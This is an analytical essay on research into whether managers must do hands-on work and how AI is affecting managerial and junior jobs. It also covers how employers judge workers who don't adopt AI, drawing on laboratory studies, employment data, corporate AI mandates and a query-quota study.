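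Better sellers can look like worse managers because of how companies choose whom to promote, even if knowing how to sell helps a manager. Suppose a company promotes people either for excellent sales or for obvious talent as leaders. The weaker sellers it promotes will nearly all be talented leaders, because otherwise they wouldn't have been promoted, but the better sellers need not be. So the study doesn't establish that being good at sales makes someone a bad manager. It does show that companies require less managerial talent from star sellers when promoting them. Everyone in the study had worked in sales, so it can't show what would happen if a company hired managers from outside the field.

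Benson and colleagues found no evidence that the former stars made up for weaker management through their own sales. This is one of their smaller findings, but it matters most for player-coaches, because a star seller who manages badly could still be worth promoting if they kept selling enough themselves. They also didn't find that the stars held on to more skilled staff. Companies may still have had a sensible reason to promote them, since the prospect of promotion gives everyone else a reason to sell. A company that wants its best engineers to become player-coaches faces the same choice between rewarding strong performers and picking the best managers. It could avoid that choice by paying excellent engineers more without giving them a team.

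### An experiment with player-coaches

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, ran an experiment in which every manager also had to do the team's work. They brought 555 people, mostly students, to a laboratory at the University of Essex and formed teams of one manager and two workers. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and the manager decided who worked on what. A team's score was its lowest result across the three types of problem.

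The researchers first tested how well each person solved such problems alone, then randomly assigned each manager to lead four different teams. If a manager's teams consistently did better than their members' test results predicted, the researchers could credit the manager's skill at managing.

Managing skill and problem-solving skill were about equally valuable in a manager. A manager one standard deviation better at managing raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, and one who was that much better at solving problems raised it by 0.21. Chesky could fairly cite the second figure as support for hands-on managers.

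But the researchers found that managers who were good at a type of problem didn't make their workers any faster at it. The managers' skill seems to have helped mainly through the problems they solved themselves, not through better advice. Advice might matter more in a year-long software project than in an eight-minute test.

The manager in the team of three was also a third of the workforce, so their own output counted for much more than a manager's does in most companies. A player-coach with 15 direct reports who spends 40% of the week on individual work contributes less than 3% of the team's hands-on hours. With five direct reports, it is about 7%. Unless such managers are far more productive than their staff, their code can't be the main reason for having them write it, so writing it has to make them better managers.

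Hands-on work also took some managers' attention away from the team. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, but the screen didn't show which type of problem was holding it down, so the manager had to ask. Weidmann and colleagues report that managers often became absorbed in their own problems. In 13% of cases, a team finished with at least one person working on something that could no longer improve its score. Managers one standard deviation above average cut that rate roughly in half. They were also better at matching workers to problems and at getting workers to try hard, although the workers earned nothing extra for a good result.

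This is useful evidence for managers staying in touch with the work. Good managers knew where the team was stuck because they paid attention to other people's work.

The same researchers found something similar in a South American grocery chain with 500 stores. A store manager one standard deviation above average raised sales by an estimated 25%, or $4.1 million a year per store. The estimate assumes the chain did not send its best managers to stores that were about to improve anyway. Better managers also let fewer products run out, though the reduction was only 0.3 percentage points. That is too small to explain much of the extra sales, but it again suggests that better managers notice what is happening on the shop floor.

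In half of the experiment's sessions, the researchers gave the manager's job to the people who most wanted it, and their teams did slightly worse than teams with randomly chosen managers. Among these volunteers, those who described themselves as outgoing and good at influencing others tended to be worse managers. Good managers did better on tests of reasoning and of deciding where to direct limited attention. So Chesky may be right to distrust managers who consider themselves good with people. But the researchers admit that short sessions with strangers can't measure skills such as settling conflicts or building relationships over years.

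This research gives the most support to the claim that managers need expertise, although much of it is correlational and some of it measures satisfaction instead of results. The claim that they need current contact with the work has less direct support, but it is hard to see how a manager could assign work or notice a bottleneck without it. The claim that managers must produce output has little support. None of these researchers compared managers who only manage with similar managers who also do some of the work. A company with several hundred teams could do so by asking a random half of its engineering managers to code one day a week and measuring how both groups of teams did a year later.

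Some teams might well be better off if their manager codes. A manager who has to use the company's software tools will learn how slow they are much sooner than one who hears about it in a meeting. But Chesky claims that every manager must do the team's work, and Gallup's engagement figures give reason to expect drawbacks as well.

### Leading AI agents

Supervising AI agents involves some managing, so a manager who has only ever led people might be good at it too. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether skill at leading people correlates with skill at leading AI agents.

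In one experiment, 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents. The teams worked on puzzles such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Every member held some clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to question them, combine their answers and decide how likely each explanation was. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

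People who led humans well usually led AI agents well too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.81 after the researchers corrected for noise in each test. Some of that came from leaders being good at puzzles, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers controlled for puzzle-solving ability, general reasoning and typing speed.

The better leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their conversations, but talking more didn't help. A positive tone went with better results in human teams but not in AI teams.

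These results count against the idea that skill at leading people will lose its value. An organisation that needs employees who can direct AI agents could sensibly look among its best people managers. An experienced manager who questions people well may have less to learn than an engineer who has always worked alone.

Expertise mattered here as well, since leaders' skill at solving similar puzzles alone was the strongest predictor of their overall contribution. The agents in this experiment also had an easy job, because they only had to share their clues when the leader asked. Agents that write software produce long pieces of work that may contain mistakes, and whoever directs them has to recognise a bad result. A good people manager who knows the field could probably learn to do that, but one who has never understood the team's work would have trouble checking it, whether it came from people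 or agents.

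## Whose jobs have shrunk so far

Employment records show who has lost jobs since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and generative AI (the kind that produces text and code) came into wide use. If AI is making managers less valuable, managers should be prominent among them. The records can't test Chesky's prediction directly, because he gave no date and nobody seems to count the managers who do none of their team's work.

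### Fewer managers at large companies

Large American companies employ fewer managers than they did a few years ago. An analysis by the employment data firm Live Data Technologies, reported by Allwork.Space (2024), found that public companies had about 6% fewer middle managers than at the height of pandemic hiring and nearly 5% fewer senior leadership positions than in 2021. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility* gives a later Live Data figure, a 6.1% fall in managerial positions between May 2022 and May 2025. If the 6% and 6.1% figures are comparable, hardly any of the decline happened after 2024.

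Managers also became a larger share of the people companies laid off. According to the Live Data figures in AEEN's article, middle managers accounted for 20% of layoffs in 2019 and 32% in 2023. Constellation Research's *An ode to middle managers* (2024), also citing Live Data, puts the 2023 share at nearly half, but it counts everyone at manager level or above. Even the 2019 share looks high, since official figures put managers at about one in every 11.5 employees, but Live Data's records probably cover mostly office workers. The increase is more informative than the level, because managers' share of the workforce can't have grown by 60% in four years. Companies must have been choosing managers for layoffs more often.

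Job advertisements for managers fell much further. US postings for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their April 2022 peak, according to data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported by Quartz. AEEN adds that entry-level and operational postings fell by at most 14% before recovering, and concludes that companies are permanently eliminating middle-management roles.

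That conclusion goes too far, because postings measure openings, not jobs. Suppose a company has 100 managers, and each year ten leave and it advertises ten posts to replace them. If it advertises only six, its postings fall by 40%, but it ends the year with only four fewer managers. If fewer managers leave because they can't find better jobs, the company can advertise fewer posts without reducing its number of managers. April 2022 was also the peak of a hiring boom, so every later month looks bad by comparison.

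Middle managers may not have declined in the American workforce as a whole. In May 2025, Slack-Jorgensen wrote in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* that their share of it was still growing. Live Data's figures for public companies could also be right if smaller companies, hospitals and public bodies kept adding managers.

### Gartner's forecast for 2026

The research and advisory firm Gartner made a prediction that is much easier to check than Chesky's. In its forecasts for 2025 and beyond, published by APMdigest, Gartner expected 20% of organisations to use AI to flatten their structure through 2026, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer told Cybersecurity Dive that this would become more feasible as AI took on more tasks and made lower-level workers more efficient. AI agents would monitor progress and make reporting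 easier.

With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast is almost certainly wrong. If a fifth of organisations employed a fifth of the middle managers and removed half of them, AI alone would have eliminated at least 10% of all middle-management jobs. Live Data found a fall of about 6% from all causes, though its figures stop in May 2025.

More recent survey results also count against it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two years of a McKinsey survey. About a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. This year 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change in total employment because of AI. It therefore seems unlikely that a fifth of organisations removed half their middle managers, though an organisation could do so without shrinking if it hired as many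 people elsewhere.

A few companies resemble the forecast. Block, for example, has cut its management layers by at least half, according to one executive. Gartner itself has become more cautious. In January, Gartner (2026) warned that business leaders were under pressure to cut their teams in pursuit of AI returns that hadn't arrived and might never. It expected some organisations to rehire for the roles they had cut.

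Allwork.Space quotes another Gartner figure, that managers now oversee three times as many employees as in 2017. This can't be true of managers in general, since a workforce of the same size would then need only a third as many of them. Gallup's surveys show a much smaller rise in team size over a longer period.

### The young people companies didn't hire

The clearest losses are among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. The latest version, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of US firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compared workers of the same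 age across the groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

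Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Resignations and dismissals combined became less common after 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy. Total employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies instead of occupations. Its May 2026 version uses the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. The paper treats a firm as an adopter of generative AI once the firm advertises for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build the technology into its operations.

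According to the 2025 version of the paper, junior employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen roughly 10% relative to senior employment after six quarters, compared with the change in the same gap at firms that hadn't adopted it. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) identified adopters in much the same way and found a milder result in July. Since October 2022, senior headcount had grown 31% more at the adopters than at other firms, and junior headcount 6% more. Junior headcount at the adopters therefore grew more slowly than senior headcount, but not more slowly than junior headcount elsewhere. The adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so AI may not have caused their growth.

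Both studies fit a wider shortage of office jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers counted about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, about 1.5 million fewer than if these jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the 1.5 million shortfall came from employers not hiring people, rather than laying them off.

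The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the economist Gad Levanon extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and found a deficit twice as large. Neither number is a count of people who lost jobs, and both analyses attribute most of the gap to positions that companies never opened or never refilled.

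### Newcomers and Chesky's two types

A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer fits neither of Chesky's categories. That person manages no one and can't usefully be called rigid, having had no job in which to refuse a change. Chesky reassured people with a growth mindset that they would cope, but willingness to learn is of limited use if employers have stopped hiring beginners.

Employment records don't measure attitudes, so they can't show whether rigid workers do worse than flexible ones. But if companies were pushing out large numbers of people who wouldn't adapt, separations would probably rise in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among young workers, separations fell instead, and the drop was no smaller where exposure to AI was highest than where it was lowest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do mention one study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed, college-educated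 workers in California.

The kind of work people do predicts job losses better than either of Chesky's categories. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or use the models to support their own work. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, the change in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points worse. Among workers aged 41 to 49, a one standard deviation increase in supportive use was associated with an employment gain of about 2 points.

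Experience seems to offer some protection. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from textbooks. The economists' measure of it includes resolving conflicts and coaching others, both of which Chesky played down when he said managers shouldn't act as therapists or mentors. It also includes mechanical knowledge, so part of the growth is unrelated to managing. But the same study lists sales managers and financial managers among the jobs with relatively low exposure to AI, because they require human interaction.

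Managers could lose out later because there are fewer beginners. If two teams of six each shrink to four, a company may decide that one manager can lead all eight people. The remaining managers would have less experience of developing new staff, and in ten years fewer people would be experienced enough to replace them.

### How much of this AI caused

AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from other changes in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Many companies had also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and were due to stop. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists the correction of over-hiring, leaner operations and automation as reasons for the loss of office jobs since late 2022, but does not break down how much each contributed.

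Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds differed between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the economists adjusted for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
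| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, where AI can't do much of the work. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

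Education explains about half. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists can't tell which is right. But they found that among occupations where few workers have degrees, employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. The pandemic's effect on graduates can't easily explain that difference.

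The pandemic explains part of the movement, but not why it has continued. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 relative to the others and had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022. They have kept falling behind since then, even after interest rates peaked. If companies had only been correcting their over-hiring, the gap should have stopped growing.

ADP's clients may also not be typical. At those firms, young workers' employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also note that other government records show similar patterns by age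 and industry.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, because no other single explanation fits the continued decline, the age pattern and the concentration in automated work. The national shortfall is probably smaller than 19%, and some of it would exist without AI.

AI can affect jobs even where it isn't doing the work. Revelio Labs found that companies have reduced hiring in exposed occupations whether or not they have deployed any AI tools, apparently because they expect to need fewer people. Those expectations can change quickly. Revelio Labs reported that postings in the most exposed occupations lagged those in the least exposed by 40% in July 2026, but by only 29% in September. The gap narrowed even though AI had not become less capable. Chief executives' predictions could reduce hiring for a while, whether or not they turn out to be correct.

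Companies' own explanations don't settle the matter. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that employers kept citing AI for layoffs. Its headline total is less than a tenth of the 1.5 million jobs that the Burning Glass Institute considers missing, partly because layoff announcements don't include jobs that never opened. The total may still overstate how many jobs AI replaced, because a company in trouble has a reason to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Sceptics suspected Block and Coinbase of doing this.

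The outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour data company Lightcast, both cited in Human Resources Director, argue that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. This is a useful test for management cuts. A company could pass it by identifying the reports, approvals or progress meetings that software has replaced, but not by simply announcing that it wants fewer layers of management.

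### AI's effect on managers

The decline in managers began too early for generative AI to have started it. Postings for middle managers peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was available. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the delivery company FedEx was cutting its officers and directors by more than 10% to become "more efficient, agile". Middle managers' unusually large share of layoffs also came in 2023, when companies had barely begun to use generative AI. Executives already wanted fewer layers of management, and AI later gave them another argument for removing them.

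AI could still have prolonged or deepened the cuts. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites a study of more than 3,100 firms in which public companies reduced their management layers after adopting AI. It also cites 2023 research by Babina and colleagues, who found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with a smaller share of middle and senior employees. These findings are the most direct evidence for an effect on managers. But companies that buy AI may already have been planning to reorganise, and research published in 2023 must mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions from data.

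The paper's model suggests such an effect would have a limit. AI reduces the routine part of the time a manager spends on each direct report, but some decisions still need a person. If those decisions take 4% of the manager's time per direct report, the manager can never lead more than 25 people, however good the AI becomes. Companies would then need fewer managers, but would always need some. The model assumes this minimum time per report rather than deriving it from data on real managers.

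Research on generative AI suggests the opposite. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the losses among junior staff, and Revelio found that senior headcount grew fastest at the companies that adopted AI. But Revelio's "senior" category covers experienced individual contributors as well as managers, so a company's senior headcount could rise while it cut managers, if it added enough senior engineers.

Revelio's postings data are harder to reconcile with a large effect on managers. Across all occupations, advertisements for middle managers fell much more than those for junior staff. But when Revelio compared occupations where AI can do much of the work with those where it can't, the gap between the two groups was heavily concentrated in junior jobs. If generative AI had caused the fall in management postings, one would expect a much steeper fall in the first group. AI could affect managers in any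 field if it replaced them by passing information around the company, as Dorsey imagines, but few companies have built such a system, so this can't explain a decline that started in 2022.

Employers also seem to want more leadership from the managers they do hire. In March 2026, Revelio Labs found that the share of postings requiring leadership had risen most for middle managers, by 3.2 percentage points in a year. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, citing Revelio's analysis, reports that postings asking for leadership skills fell by 8% over the year, while other postings fell by 20%. Jobs that require leadership now pay about 40% more than comparable jobs that don't, up from almost nothing two years ago. That increase is so large that it probably partly reflects how employers write their advertisements.

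An advertisement for a player-coach would also ask for leadership, so these figures don't show that employers want managers who only manage. They would fit Chesky's prediction if companies were replacing pure people managers with player-coaches. Even then, employers would still be paying for the ability to lead people, and expecting it from more of their hires.

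## What counts as refusing to change

Employers also have trouble identifying Chesky's rigid workers, because they have to infer from people's behaviour whether they are unwilling to change. Someone who never opens the company's AI tool may be rigid, or may never have received a licence.

A rigid worker, in the literal sense, refuses change in general, however good the case for it. Probably few people are like that. An employer could identify them by addressing every other reason for refusing and seeing who still refused. Hardly any employers do this, so most of the evidence is about people who don't use AI, a larger and more varied group.

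In the Versolexis transcript, Chesky describes designing a child's ventilator around the time he left art school. The hospital wanted a machine simple enough for anyone to learn, but the nurse technicians took pride in being the only ones who could work the complicated kind. Chesky treated their position as something the design had to allow for, rather than dismissing them as rigid. He wanted a machine that everyone could use "without threatening people's jobs".

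### Why people don't use AI

An employer who wants non-users to start would have to respond differently depending on why they hold back.

| Reason for not using AI | What would probably change it |
|---|---|
| No access, or no time to learn | A licence and some working hours to practise |
| Little skill | Training |
| The tool did the task badly | A better tool, or a different task |
| An ethical or professional objection | For some people, nothing |
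| Fear of training a replacement | A believable promise about jobs |
| Unwillingness to change at all | Possibly nothing |

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) lists the reasons of 38 respondents who used no generative AI in their software work. About 23% lacked the skills or the time, 21% didn't need it, and 19% thought the tools weren't good enough. Another 13% worried about security, 10% faced company or legal restrictions, and 10% didn't know about the tools or what they could do. Each group has fewer than ten people, so the percentages are rough. Only those who saw no need sound much like the rigid workers Chesky describes, and some of them may have been right. But few people would describe themselves as rigid in a survey, so a survey would miss most of those who are.

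Ethical objections are different because better software won't necessarily resolve them. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), scientists who write programs most often mentioned harm to the environment (25 times) and the practices of AI companies, such as how they train their models (24 times). Five comments treated AI use as a breach of professional standards. One scientist wanted to know what the code did, and thought the best way was to write it personally. These people may be flexible about everything else, but if their jobs come to require AI, they'll face the same trouble as someone who is rigid.

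A contributor to the human resources publication UNLEASH (2026) pointed out that employees who expect AI to replace them have little reason to help install it. After Block dismissed 4,000 people and credited its AI tools, even an adaptable employee at another company could expect to be replaced. Some staff secretly undermine their employer's AI strategy, which Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) attributes to poor communication. Secret sabotage and open refusal can both come from fear of being replaced, and neither shows that a person dislikes change.

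Others may avoid AI, or hide that they use it, because they understand that their boss would trust them less for using it. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but not judging the quality of the work. Employees had a 68% chance of being trusted if they hadn't used AI and a 24% chance if they had.

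### A nurse, a translator and an engineer

A nurse who distrusts a computer alert because it has often been wrong is responding to experience, which is close to the opposite of being rigid. For example, a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. The maker has since revised the software. The nurse would start to be rigid if the hospital installed a much more accurate alert and the nurse kept ignoring it without checking.

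A translator who refuses to correct machine translations at lower pay is objecting to the pay. Suppose the translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, or $250 a day. If an agency offers 4 cents a word for correcting a machine's draft, and the translator can carefully correct 4,000 words a day, the daily pay falls to $160. The agency could find out whether the translator objects to the technology by offering 7 cents, which would bring the daily pay to $280. But if every agency pays 4 cents, the translator may lose the work anyway, as Chesky predicts rigid workers will, despite not being rigid.

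Illustrators and other artists already face pressure to use generative AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that artists tried to abstain from it as a form of resistance, but some employers and clients made them use it. Employers' and clients' attitudes varied widely, so an artist who seems rigid to one client might suit another.

An engineer who uses AI every day but opposes a usage quota isn't resisting AI or change. The engineer could still miss the quota in a week spent mostly thinking through a design, and would then look the same in the company's records as a colleague who refused to try the tools.

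### Shopify, Coinbase and Accenture

Employers have nevertheless begun to issue AI mandates, which require staff to use AI and are backed by reviews, promotion or dismissal. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, issued one of the best known in a memo in April 2025. He published the memo himself because he expected it to leak, according to Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as “baseline expectation”* (2025).

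The memo makes effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Teams must rely heavily on AI when they make prototypes, and before asking for more staff they must show why AI can't do the work. Shopify would also add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In the passage reposted by the programmer Willison (2025), Lütke told employees they were "welcome to try" opting out but said he couldn't see it working. In that passage he set no minimum amount of use and didn't threaten to dismiss anyone. He thought many people gave up because their first prompt didn't produce what they wanted, which is a problem of skill.

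A year later, in the podcast interview *Tobi Lütke* (2026), Lütke said that use of the tools "skyrocketed" as soon as the memo went out. Shopify already rated people by their impact, and of two equally good programmers, the one who had taken to AI now had more impact. Lütke thought it would be unkind not to tell the other one. He also conceded that when he wrote the memo, it was still really hard to get value out of AI. An employee who tried the tools that spring and found them poor may therefore have been right, and would have been rigid only if they refused to try again once the tools improved.

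Coinbase gave its engineers much less time. In 2025, Armstrong bought every engineer licences for two AI coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some people at the company expected adoption to take several quarters, but Armstrong told engineers to get set up by the end of the week, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Some who missed the deadline had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, but Armstrong said on a podcast that others didn't, "and they got fired".

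These are among the clearest known dismissals for not adopting AI, but the deadline tested little more than whether engineers obeyed an instruction. An engineer who set up Cursor on Friday and never opened it again would have passed, while one who was busy with an urgent repair or wanted to see evidence first might have failed.

The consulting firm Accenture judges employees by their ability to retrain. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told analysts that the firm was dismissing people for whom retraining "is not a viable path for the skills we need" (The Irish Times, *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI*, 2025). By that standard, an employee who was eager to change could still lose the job. Fortune (2025) reported that retraining staff was the first part of the plan and dismissals the second.

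Accenture's workforce had fallen by more than 11,000 in three months, but that number doesn't show how many people failed to retrain, because clients were also buying fewer projects and the US government was cutting its spending on consultants. Accenture later grew again, from 779,000 employees to 786,000. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Sweet had also tied promotions to proficiency with AI, so an employee who can't or won't learn it may keep the job but not be promoted.

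### AI in performance reviews

Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026, then changed its reviews in January to offer its best performers bonuses of 200% or more. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes how one employee began ranking colleagues by how many tokens they used. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leading user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million.

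Some Meta employees ran AI agents for hours to raise their totals on a leaderboard of AI token use. Others reportedly had agents make meaningless code changes or used transcription bots, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026). The employee who built the leaderboard removed it within days of the first press report. Amazon closed a similar one in May. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) quotes senior vice president Dave Treadwell telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

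Token counts have some value as a measure. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told the investment firm First Round that token spending was "a cool proxy for value", though he had no quota and didn't want people inflating the figures with scripts. Lütke has since said that Shopify's ranking had bad effects right away and that the company has dropped it. Employees' internal profiles still show how their token use compares with their department's.

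Companies also measure logins, hours on an AI platform, or the share of code that AI writes. All of these are easy to inflate. An engineer can raise AI's share of the code by accepting long, clumsy programs instead of writing short ones by hand. Airbnb tracks both tokens and AI's share of its code.

By July, rising costs had led companies to reconsider what they reward, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026). The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, Stoller reported in December in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026). That seems sensible, because employees usually have to estimate the time they save, and an hour saved is worth little to the company unless it goes to something useful.

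### A quota of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on AI quotas comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medical-device company in China. In March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

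The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant, and by the end of June, 59% had. The rule applied everywhere at once, so there was no group to compare against, and the tool was new, so some of these people might have tried it anyway. But such a sudden increase suggests that many non-users had only needed some pressure to start.

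The quota also produced a lot of pointless use. Employees left much of the quota until the last days of the month, and few exceeded it. Gong and colleagues had access to the queries and found that nearly a third were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

Three months later, headquarters halved the quota after employees complained that it took too much time. Some local branches switched immediately, others waited, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year, partly because headquarters had announced the change in an informal memo.

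| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who stopped exactly at the quota | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded it by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeats or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimated that the lower quota cut use by about 29 queries per employee each month, of which about 26 were repeats or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7% more. The sales data cover only eight branches, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the lower quota clearly didn't hurt sales.

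Employees who had tried the assistant before anyone required it also submitted fewer pointless queries once the quota fell. They were much like the engineer who uses AI daily but opposes a quota. Managers cut their pointless queries more than other staff did. The employees who complained were right about the quota, and headquarters had listened to them without looking at the usage data.

### How many people hold back

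Survey estimates of how common reluctance is vary widely, partly because companies that sell AI pay for many of the surveys. Glean, which sells AI software to employers, reports that 87% of "digital workers" use AI at work. It also reports that these users spend an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI missing context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Glean has an interest in presenting AI use as normal and the extra work as a problem it can solve, but that work might be one reason people hold back.

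Colleagues' use of AI can also put people off using it. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp Labs surveyed 1,150 American employees and found that people were using AI to produce work that looked passable but that someone else had to fix, according to Futurism. Business Insider reported that the chief executive of one recruitment company received so many AI-written messages from staff that she banned the use of AI for internal communication, a rule that any employee who had refused to write messages that way would already have been following.

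Executives tend to be more satisfied with AI at work than their staff are. In a 2025 survey by Writer, another seller of AI software, about 75% of executives thought their company had adopted generative AI successfully, but only 45% of employees agreed. Writer also reported that 31% of employees, and 41% of millennials and Generation Z, were "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. But Writer counted refusing to use AI tools as sabotage, so these figures combine people who damage AI projects with people who only decline to take part.

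The age difference is still interesting because people often imagine a rigid employee as someone near retirement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that younger workers also used AI more, and that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. That gap may have narrowed since then. Many of the workers mentioned employer restrictions or a need for training, which have little to do with rigidity. Young people who know AI well may also be more willing to refuse a particular tool because they can compare it with better ones.

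Marketplace's *Workers aren't getting what they want from AI* (2025) describes a Stanford survey of about 1,500 workers that found a gap between what AI tools could do and what workers wanted from them. In a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, over half of employees said they had less say in adopting new technology than they wanted, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

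### Whether pressure works

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American screenwriters, won a rule in its 2023 contract that studios can't require a writer to use AI, although writers may use it if the studio agrees. The rule protects writers whatever their reason for refusing, so it may shelter a few who are simply rigid. It also means studios have to persuade writers that a tool is worth using, and will find out from them if it isn't.

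Employers can reply that people seldom change their habits without pressure, and that a person who has never tried a tool can't know whether it is bad. Most staff at the Chinese company ignored a useful assistant until they had to try it, and some people at Coinbase wanted several quarters for something Armstrong thought should take days.

A law firm increased its use of AI without a quota. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes research by Arvind Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, who observed two of the firm's divisions for nearly two years. The divisions were almost identical in size, pay and type of work, and both received the same AI tool for drafting contracts. One division's manager presented the tool to the paralegals as a way to work faster. They used it only for their existing tasks and said they felt like cogs in a machine.

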